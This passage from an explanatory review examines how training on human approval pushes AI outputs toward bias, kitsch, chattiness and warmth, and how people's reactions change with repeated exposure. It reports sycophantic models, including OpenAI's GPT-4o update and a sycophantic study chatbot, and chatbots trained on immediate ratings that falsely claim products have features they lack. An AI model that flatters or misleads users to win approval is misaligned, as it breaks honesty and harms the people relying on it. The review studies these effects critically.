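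Reward models can also change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward score. Of the people an automatic classifier had not labelled White, it labelled an average of 89.2% White after optimization with HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward. People it had labelled White before optimization almost always kept that label. Optimizing with PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

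Human approval may not be the only cause. CLIP, an image–text model that HPS builds on, has no preference training, yet it turned 36.2% of non-White people White. The classifier also used CLIP, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. Reward models also scored men higher in occupations where most workers are men, and women higher in many occupations where most are women. They seem partly to reward whatever is typical, and optimization then makes it nearly universal.

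### Stories that please

Kitsch is art that aims at easy appeal. The philosopher Tomáš Kulka gives three conditions for it: its subject triggers a ready-made emotion, people recognize that subject instantly, and the treatment adds little to what they already associate with it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models meet these conditions because next-word prediction makes conventional phrasing likely, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then favours whatever most people like.

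To test this, they took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from a one-sentence summary of each. The 101 raters did not know who had written which story. In 67% of ratings, they enjoyed the AI story more. Whether they found it kitschier depended on what they meant by the word:

| What the rater meant by kitsch | Ratings that called the AI story kitschier |
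|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 70.6% |
| Ironic or quirky, for a particular taste | 42.2% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 31.8% |

The first two meanings are close to Kulka's. Raters who chose the second had an estimated 80% chance of enjoying the AI story if they found it kitschier than the human one, compared with 52% if they found the human story kitschier. Fluency theories of liking would predict this.

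Klinge and colleagues tested only one model and didn't compare it with a version that had no approval training. So their results show that the stories are sentimental and popular, but not how much of this comes from approval training and how much from imitating ordinary prose.

Readers trained in creative writing are harder to please than general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by three AI models with passages by writers with master's degrees in creative writing, all in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, general readers chose the AI passage as better written about 57% of the time and readers with creative-writing degrees about 27% of the time, judging by the reported odds. The trained readers also agreed with each other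 much more (0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, where 0 is chance). Clichés explained part of their dislike of the AI passages.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of one author at a time. General readers now chose the AI passage for quality 70% of the time, and trained readers 58%. This training used books instead of ratings, and both groups liked the resulting prose more. So general readers liked the models' usual style, but it was not the style they liked most, even at first sight. A style meant to please everyone can be like the 10% sugar drink in the earlier example, which neither group of customers liked best.

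### Style on voting sites

On Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, a model can win votes with the manner of its answers as well as their content. In 2024 the site's operators published ratings that adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Their method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + g))),

where d is the difference in the models' underlying strength and g is the advantage that one answer's style gives it. If two models are equally strong but one has a style advantage of 0.4, it wins 60% of the votes. Length turned out to matter most, and the adjustment moved some models up the ranking and others down. However, a longer answer may also contain more useful information, so the adjustment can remove some real quality along with the style.

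The best-known dispute over this followed Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta announced that its Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. But voters had seen an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. When LMArena later tested the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

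The chatty answers were closer to a superstimulus for people who compare two answers once and move on than to reward hacking in the sense of fooling a reward model, because voters did choose them. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, so style may not explain the whole drop. Developers who compete for votes are in the same position as the record labels in the loudness game, because if only one developer tones down its model's answers, it will fall in the ranking.

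### Retraining on the outputs people pick

Approval can shape a generator without a reward model. Midjourney, an image service, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. Developers can train new generators on a public dataset of these chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this cycle repeats.

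In their model, a generator produces K outputs, and a user picks output x with probability e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. The next generator learns to imitate only the outputs that users picked. If K is very large, an output's share of production changes in each round according to

new share = old share × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r over all outputs).

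Outputs that score above average become more common, and those below average become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary. It therefore keeps rising until every output has the highest score that the first generator could reach.

For example, suppose a generator starts with 10% sentimental pictures (r = 1), 45% landscapes (r = 0.5) and 45% abstract pictures (r = 0), and K is very large.

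| Rounds of retraining | Sentimental | Landscape | Abstract | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 71% | 26% | 2% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 0.02% | 0.99 |

Landscapes become more common at first because they score above the average, then less common as the average rises past their score. The loss of variety has limits because outputs tied for the highest score all remain, in their original proportions to one another. The change is slower with four choices than with a very large number, but its direction is the same.

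After t rounds with a large K, the result is the same as training on the reward r with a penalty strength of β = 1/t, so repeated retraining works like a steadily weakening penalty. In the theorem, the cycle can make rare outputs common, but unlike the saturation example, it can't produce a picture that the first generator would never have made. It also has no reward model to hack, because people choose every picture that survives, and the cycle amplifies their first reactions.

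Mixing in real data restrains the process. If users choose from four outputs and their picks make up less than a quarter of the training examples, the theorem limits how far the generator can drift from the real data. Ferbach and colleagues also ran the cycle on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a classifier in place of human users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. When it favoured pictures it could classify confidently, some kinds of object still crowded out others, although the rule didn't single out any kind. Adding real photographs in each round kept the proportions roughly equal, and the average score still rose a little.

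The theorem assumes that everyone has the same r. If half the users score abstract pictures 1 and landscapes 0, and the other half do the reverse, a style that has become rare grows by a factor of about (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54 per round when K is large. Both styles would survive, so a generator that learns from people with different tastes should lose less variety than the table suggests.

### Popular taste as a legitimate target

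Most raters enjoyed GPT-4o's stories and preferred attractive faces. A developer could fairly ask why a model should give people anything else, and whether "kitsch" is more than a snobbish label used by critics. Ortlieb and Carbon (2019), in *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art*, lend this objection some support by arguing that kitsch and challenging art meet different needs. They propose that people who feel vulnerable want familiar things with warm associations, while people who feel safe become curious and want something new. They cite two studies in which people found decorative objects less kitschy after thinking about threats to their existence, but regard this evidence as preliminary.

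Guo and colleagues reply to the related argument that pleasing the majority is a practical default. They say it sacrifices people with unusual tastes and pushes them to conform. This objection is weak when users can change the default but strong when the model ignores an explicit request. Developers can please the majority and still follow unusual requests. Google's Nano Banana, for example, makes conventionally beautiful pictures and also follows requests for unattractive ones.

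Reward models are also doubtful measures of popular taste. About 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and all of them had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to qualify. Its developers trained it only on image pairs that almost all the annotators agreed on, so pictures that some people loved and others disliked had little influence on the score. Flux Krea, an image generator that its developers tuned to their own taste, followed Guo and colleagues' unusual prompts better than the other generators in its family.

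Ortlieb and Carbon's account points to another problem with a single score, even one based on a perfect sample of the public. If the same person wants a sentimental story on a bad day and a difficult one on a good day, an average over both days will favour the kind of story that suits the raters' more common mood.

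## Frozen reward models and audiences that adapt

The raters who preferred GPT-4o's sentimental stories read each one once. Someone who asked for such a story every evening might tire of them within a month, but a reward model trained on one-off choices would score the thirtieth story as highly as the first. A frozen reward model is one that developers do not update after collecting its data, while its audience goes on changing. The argument that this causes a problem has four premises and a conclusion:

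1. Approval data record people's early reactions.
2. Reactions change with exposure.
3. They change differently for different features of an output.
4. Training favours the features that get the strongest early reactions.
5. Therefore, a frozen reward model overstates lasting approval.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because reactions can also improve with exposure. If people came to like the favoured features more over time, a frozen reward model would understate lasting approval. So the argument also requires that strong early reactions fade. If all reactions faded equally, the reward model would overstate how much people like the outputs but still rank them correctly, as may have happened in Chatbot Arena. The ranking would be wrong only if strong early reactions faded more than weak ones.

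### What approval data record

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training relies on preference labels from single sessions because they are cheap to collect, and that these labels give too much weight to whatever feels supportive in the moment. A paid labeller who has compared thousands of replies may be more tired of AI prose than the public is, but has not spent a month reading the same model's jokes and reassurances every day.

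Thumbs-up ratings come from regular users, so they reflect some exposure, but they also have timing problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots in a live product, reports that users often skipped rating an early clarifying question and rated the final answer instead. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots say things like "thank you" and "have a good night". A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers and flattery. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

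People also judge a reply differently once they have had time to use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users' immediate assessments often did not match their later reflections. The paper suggests that immediate feedback overestimates a model's performance because people notice fluency at once and usefulness later. This is hindsight rather than habituation, because users are learning how good the reply was, not tiring of it. Early approval could be too optimistic in either case.

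### A month with warm and cold chatbots

The best evidence on how reactions to chatbots change comes from the randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warm chatbot's lead over a colder one shrank. They controlled the manner of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. A multiplier, λ, set its strength. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself; at −1 it was formal and impersonal; at 0 it behaved normally. Prompting would have been easier, but users can override a prompt. When simulated users asked for a different manner, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25.

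Kirk and colleagues studied 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ between −1 and 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 1,820 reached the end.

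The table compares the warm models (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Warm models' average lead | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
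| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

The warm models lost 0.17 points of engagingness per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or 6.8 points between the first session and the twentieth. Slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold models more engaging over time, as mere exposure would predict. If both trends continued linearly, the warm models' lead would disappear at about session 32, but habituation usually levels off, so that might never happen.

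A developer who tested only the first session would have overstated the warm models' average lead for the month by about half, and their final lead by more than two and a half times. The developer would still have correctly identified the warm models as more engaging, since people found them so throughout. The error matters when warmth has a drawback. If making a model warmer also made it less accurate, and users minded that as much as losing 6 points of engagingness, they would prefer the warmer model in the first session but not after about the fourteenth.

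Engagingness peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower for the warmest model, a drop that Kirk and colleagues compare to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Personal conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but that advantage later disappeared. Helpfulness was stable with respect to the chatbot's manner but varied with the topic, and ratings for personal conversations fell by 0.28 points a session.

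Kirk and colleagues interpret the growing sadness as wanting that outlasts liking. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a growing craving. When offered the chance to say goodbye on unpaid time, 44% of people accepted, and the rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold models. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that warm models added one such person for every 23 users. The classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but not enough evidence to call them true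 attachment or addiction.

The month of conversations with warm models did not improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and was still less lonely two weeks after going back. Most of these people used AI mainly for productivity, so a chatbot can harm people socially in ways that ratings of its replies would miss, even if they don't treat it as a friend.

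### The single-session group and other limits

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people from the same pool, who used the chatbot in one session and answered a survey about a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their later intentions to seek AI companionship (1.3 points, compared with 5.8 after a month of use). This suggests the effect depends on repeated use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the difference in results could have other causes.

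The single-session group doesn't help explain the fall in engagingness, because its members did not rate the chatbot again at the end of the month. A better control would be people who met the warm chatbot for the first time in week four. Weariness with the study is still an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected the warm and cold groups alike.

Each person also used only one model. With no other to compare it with, they may have come to see their chatbot as normal and rated it nearer the middle of the scale, even if they enjoyed it as much as before. The stable helpfulness ratings don't rule this out, because there was no gap in helpfulness between the warm and cold models that could have narrowed. The researchers also paid participants to keep a fixed schedule, so bored users could not gradually stop using the chatbot and keen ones could not talk for longer.

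Kirk and colleagues posted the trial as a preprint in December 2025. Papers from 2026 still cite that version, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

### Could the lead have shrunk by chance?

Regression to the mean is a rival explanation for any fading appeal. An unusually high score is usually partly luck, so the next score tends to be lower even if nobody's feelings have changed. Suppose true appeal varies across chatbot styles with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 to each test. True differences then account for 9/(9 + 16) = 36% of the variance in scores, so a style that scores 10 points above average will, on average, score only 3.6 points above average in a second test. This 64% fall is close to the 62% fall in the warm models' lead.

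Regression to the mean is a poor explanation of the trial's results. Kirk and colleagues chose the warm and cold settings before anyone in the trial had rated them, so they did not pick the warm models because of lucky scores. About 800 people used each kind of model, which averages out most individual luck. Regression would also cause one drop between the first score and the second, whereas Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend across 20 sessions.

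Errors in the reward model explain disappointment after training much better than habituation does. A learning algorithm searches for outputs with the highest scores, so it tends to find ones that the reward model has overrated. People may then like those outputs less than predicted the first time they see them. Showing the outputs to new users would separate the two explanations, because reward model errors would disappoint them too, while habituation would affect only regular users.

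### Affirmation that did not fade

The study closest to a replication had partly different results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. People who used a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise.

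People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. They felt more understood from the start, and that feeling grew faster, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Other measures, such as mood, stayed flat or declined slightly. In Kirk's trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the weeks passed.

The trials differ in ways that could explain this. Twelve sessions may be too few to see much fading. At the rate of fading in Kirk's trial, the warm models would still have led by about 7 points at the twelfth session. Ibrahim and colleagues also kept the tone constant and varied only agreement, and people may tire of jokes and professions of feeling but not of agreement. Kirk's warm models were also more sycophantic, so that trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

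If this explanation is right, the argument against frozen reward models applies only to some features. People may keep liking agreement as much as they did at first. The harm was to their satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Like the lottery winners who took less pleasure in small things, people in the sycophantic group may have been comparing ordinary company with something easier.

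### Ratings that change from one session to the next

Reactions can also change for reasons unrelated to the output. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs.

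Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more the two models differed. Random mistakes alone would produce about the same difference whatever the gap, so some people probably changed how they decided. Some came to consider fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered or because they were tired. The models also made worse predictions for people whose choices were least stable, and these errors grew over time.

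Judgements of AI outputs are unstable too, although the evidence is thinner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones, where chance would give 50%. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one annotator rated the same AI images twice, six months apart, and the two sets of ratings agreed moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Most of the ratings that changed moved by one step on the scale, with no clear shift in one direction.

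Random changes of this kind would make preferences look weaker than they are, so they would not make a reward model overstate approval. If raters reverse their answer 10% of the time at random, a real preference of 95% appears in the data as 86%. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, the estimated reward gap would be 1.8 instead of 3. Fading, by contrast, makes early preferences look more durable than they are.

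But inconsistency can be systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference, because people without an opinion still answer when asked. They found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was biased in one direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Collecting such ratings repeatedly would not show how preferences change, because some of the raters had no preference to begin with.

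### Does training favour strong first impressions?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes research showing that people prefer responses that agree with them and rate assertive ones as more factual than they are, and that reward models favour longer ones. After three short exchanges with each of Ibrahim's chatbots, 54.6% of people wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

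Commercial models have moved in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warm, relationship-seeking behaviour, as scored by another AI model, rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their Llama model at λ = 0.28, below the peak at 0.5. This fits the idea that training on first reactions makes models warmer, but companies may also have made them warmer on purpose.

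OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a clearer case because the company described what it changed. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, after good results in automated tests and a user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

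The episode supports the premise that training on approval favours pleasing features. It is weaker evidence that these features lose their appeal, because the problem became obvious within days, before most users could have tired of the flattery. OpenAI may be right that it focused too much on short-term feedback, but it did not publish ratings showing that the same users liked the model less over time. Some people may have disliked the flattery immediately, and others may never have minded it.

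OpenAI responded by giving less weight to early approval. It said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality even when user tests looked good, and would treat testers' informal judgements as more important.

### Four predictions

If the argument is right, it predicts four things about AI systems trained on early approval. Only three have had a direct test.

| Prediction | Evidence | Status |
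|---|---|---|
| Strong first impressions fade with use | Kirk's warm models lost most of their lead, but Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot kept its advantages | Tested, with mixed results |
| Ratings of usefulness stay stable | No change in the gap between warm and cold models, but a fall for personal conversations | Tested, partly confirmed |
| People come to like plain outputs more | Kirk's cold models became more engaging | Confirmed in one trial |
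| A whole population tires of a common style | "Both are bad" votes rose in Chatbot Arena | Not tested directly |

There is also weaker evidence of fading. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn onwards. Boredom is only one possible cause, because people with unsolved problems may have longer conversations and the system used its tools less often in later turns.

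Kirk's participants grew to like the cold models while the study paid them to keep talking, but ordinary users might leave before that happens. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with an "objective" chatbot at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Users can also dislike a switch to a plainer chatbot because they valued the earlier one. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports research in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. People who have never used anything warmer may therefore come to like plain outputs more easily than people who have.

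Style fatigue across a population would differ from one person's boredom with one chatbot because people would meet the same style in many places. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in 2025, all starting from the same default personality. People who never use it still read emails and articles written with it. Habituation generalizes to similar stimuli, so people could already be tired of a phrase or manner when they meet it in a new product.

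Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, provide evidence for one condition that would make this more likely. Among 30,076 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where human-configured agents post, each agent's output became less varied over several weeks, and the agents became slightly more like one another. The researchers measured the text, though, not whether readers got tired of it. Chatbot Arena votes do record people's reactions, but the rise in "both are bad" votes could reflect higher expectations of accuracy as easily as boredom with a style.

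Updating a reward model with ordinary comparisons would help with this kind of fatigue, because new raters would already be tired of the style. It would not reveal that one user's affection for a warm chatbot fades over a month, because the new raters would also be seeing each reply for the first time.

### The case for freezing

Even if frozen reward models overstate lasting approval, someone could still prefer them to models that developers keep updating. People's boredom doesn't lower a frozen model's scores, so it creates no pressure to make outputs more stimulating.

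A fixed target also gives a system less incentive to change what people want, as a system could with Bob and the conspiracy theories. A system could similarly change people's desire for companionship. In Kirk's trial, people who had used warm models for a month were more interested in AI companionship, and those who felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations tended to want it more. If developers retrained a reward model on these people's ratings every month, and their new wishes affected those ratings, each version could be warmer than the last.

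However, the same participants found the warm models less engaging over time, so retraining on engagingness would push the other way. Whether updates cause escalation or correct it may depend on whether developers measure wanting or liking.

Unstable preferences are another reason for caution about updating. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should adapt when people change their minds after reflection, but not when their answers change because they are tired. Choices alone don't show which has happened. A frozen reward model reflects neither kind of change, while one updated weekly would reflect both.

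OpenAI's account offers some practical support for keeping an older signal, since its main reward signal had restrained flattery until the update weakened it. But OpenAI does not say that this signal was frozen, and it still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. OpenAI also changes its models often. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new training.

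Freezing also cannot prevent a model from changing its audience by accident. The steered models in Kirk's trial did not learn from their users during the month, yet people who used the warm ones came to see their chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. Their belief that AI is actually conscious also rose by 4.9 points, an effect that did not appear after a single session. A frozen reward model would neither add reward for these changes nor penalize them.

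## Collecting and using reactions to repeated exposure

A developer who wants to know how people will feel about an output after a month has to collect their reactions after the first one, then decide how to train on them. Most existing methods were designed for slightly different problems.

### Judging the same designs repeatedly

The psychologists Claus-Christian Carbon and Helmut Leder introduced the repeated evaluation technique in 2005 to reproduce some of the effect of long use in one session. People rate how attractive each design is, judge all the designs on a series of other qualities, and then rate their attractiveness again. With car interiors, people tended to find innovative designs unattractive at first and more attractive by the last rating. Carbon (2023), in *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding*, calls this a common pattern, in which people reject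 something because it is new and later enjoy it for the same reason.

He also reports an experiment with two versions of the *Mona Lisa*, the yellowed painting in the Louvre and a more colourful one from Leonardo's studio, now in the Prado. People usually dislike the Prado version. But after inspecting it for ten minutes and describing its properties, people rated blends of the two paintings as artistically better the closer the blends were to the Prado version. People who inspected the Louvre version showed the opposite pattern. Raters therefore need to spend equal time on every design, as in tests of mere exposure.

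The technique takes more of each rater's time than a single rating, and an hour of concentrated rating may not have the same effect as a month of ordinary use. People who heard a favourite chorus 20 times in a row came to dislike it, while people who heard music once a day, usually while doing something else, liked it more. *Back to the future* (2025) tested sounds for electric cars, ranging from familiar engine noise to musical, futuristic sounds. Drivers would hear such a sound every day, mostly without attending to it, so neither one hearing nor an hour of rating would closely match their experience.

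If a developer already knows which feature makes outputs win quick comparisons, it may be cheaper to match the outputs on that feature before people choose, just as streaming services match the loudness of songs.

### Waiting for hindsight

A developer can also ask for the rating later, but people who tire of a product may leave before anyone asks. Suppose 60 of 100 users still rate a chatbot 8 after a month and the other 40 would rate it 3. If 30 of those 40 have left, the remaining users give an average of 7.3, while the average for all 100 would be 6. Google's researchers avoided a similar problem in their study of ads by assigning people to groups at random and following them for months, which few developers would want to do for every new model.

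Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the delay instead. In their main example, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full list of features and the shopper can't. Under ordinary training, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so a false claim that a television has 8K resolution earns a good rating. In the new method, training has an extra stage:

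1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television lacks 8K.
3. The evaluator compares two such episodes with the outcomes included, and the chatbot trains on these comparisons.

The simulated outcome depends on the product the shopper chose, not on what the chatbot claimed about it. Exaggeration therefore can't improve the outcome, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

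Language models evaluated the chatbots during training, but 200 people then tested the finished versions. They rated their satisfaction after deciding, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

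| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A test that stopped at the first rating would have found the two chatbots about equal.

However, these shoppers changed their minds because they found out that the advice was wrong, not because of repetition. That can happen only when a fact about the product can contradict the first impression, and a joke has no such fact to discover. A language model could simulate how someone would react to a joke's thirtieth telling, but the simulation would be only as good as its information about how amusement fades, which is what the developer was trying to measure. Liang and colleagues also warn that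 a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages.

### Adding exposure history to the reward model

The most direct remedy is a reward model that estimates r(x, h), where x is the output and h is the person's exposure history. For the two invented items in the first section, such a model would predict that 95% of people prefer the jingle on first hearing and fewer than 1% by the tenth.

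To train a model on reactions to repeated exposure, a developer would have to vary exposure deliberately. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons. Collecting that many at each of five levels of exposure would take about 324,000, and the raters would also have to spend time with the outputs between comparisons. Comparisons alone would still miss boredom that affects every output equally. The model could learn that a listener now prefers B to A, but not that the listener would prefer silence to both. Detecting that requires absolute ratings, or "neither" as an option.

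Published models of this kind seem to use people's past choices, not their past exposure. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a few of a new person's choices and have it predict the next one without retraining. They prove that a simple version can fail even with unlimited examples, because choices reveal strong preferences poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, a person chooses the better output 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher, and 98% of the time if it is 4 points higher. The gap in scores quadruples, but the lead in choices only about doubles, from 46 percentage points (73 − 27) to 96 (98 − 2). A model that multiplies the lead by a fixed number, set to be right for a gap of 1, would estimate a gap of 4 as about 2.1.

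The proposed solution is to add the time people take to choose, since close decisions tend to take longer. This helped in tests on synthetic and real decisions. But the impossibility proof applies to a one-layer model with this fixed multiplier. Choice frequencies do determine the gap in the formula, so a more flexible model might not need response times.

Response time could also help measure reactions to repeated exposure, if people hesitate more over a favourite they are starting to tire of. But people answer faster with practice, and a developer would have to separate the two effects. Carbon cites estimates that private taste accounts for about 75% of people's liking for artworks and 40% of their judgements of how attractive faces are. If boredom is equally personal, a developer would have to choose between a misleading average curve and a separate curve for each person, which would be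 expensive.

### Updating as preferences change

A system can keep learning from new ratings instead of predicting how reactions will change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested this in *PEARL* using 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. For each prompt, their system chooses one of four recorded answers, learns how the user rated it, and updates its predictions. It explores unfamiliar kinds of answer more for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

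The system also forgets selectively. When a prediction is further off than usual for a user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that answer, but not about other features. If someone who liked short answers starts to want long ones, it can relearn their taste in length without relearning that they care about accuracy.

To simulate changing preferences, the researchers reversed some users' ratings after the initial training, so that the best answers for each of these users became the worst. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

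| Users with reversed ratings | No updating | Simple updating | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

Once half the users had changed, the model without updates did no better than random choice, and at 75% it did worse. With no reversal, PEARL and simple updating performed about equally (0.681 and 0.684), so being ready for change barely reduced performance. The experiment used only the 18.5% of interactions in which the four ratings differed widely, which probably makes the choice of answer matter more than it usually would.

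Imperfect updating can still be useful. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) study software assistants that learn which tool a user habitually prefers, such as one coffee-ordering app over another. Their main guarantee assumes that the learned habits converge on the real ones, an assumption that can fail when preferences drift. They show that the method still helps if its remaining error is small enough compared with the error of a language model choosing alone.

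The main limitation here is that satiation comes from the system's own outputs, whereas the researchers imposed the drift in PEARL's test, and it would have happened whatever the system showed. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) similarly models shoppers' interests as changing over time while the system learns which parts of product reviews to summarize for them, but the summaries do not cause the changes.

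PEARL learns only from the answers it chooses, so it can mistake a temporary decline for a lasting change of taste. Suppose a user's rating of a playful style falls from 8 to 4 through overuse, and the system switches to a plain style that scores 6. Two weeks later the playful style would score 8 again, but the system is still showing plain answers and correctly predicting 6. Because its predictions are accurate, it is unlikely to try the playful style again.

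Roy and colleagues' method has a different weakness. It compares each rating with a baseline from the user's earlier ratings, to allow for people who always rate generously. If someone slowly tires of everything, the baseline falls too, so the method may detect little of the decline.

### Variety and spacing

A system can also avoid some satiation without measuring it, by varying what it shows. Roy and colleagues do this within a single summary. When their system picks review sentences, it scores each candidate as

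λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar sentence already chosen,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance matters. With λ = 0.7, a sentence with relevance 0.8 that nearly repeats an earlier one (similarity 0.9) scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A less relevant sentence (0.6) on a new point (similarity 0.1) scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 and wins.

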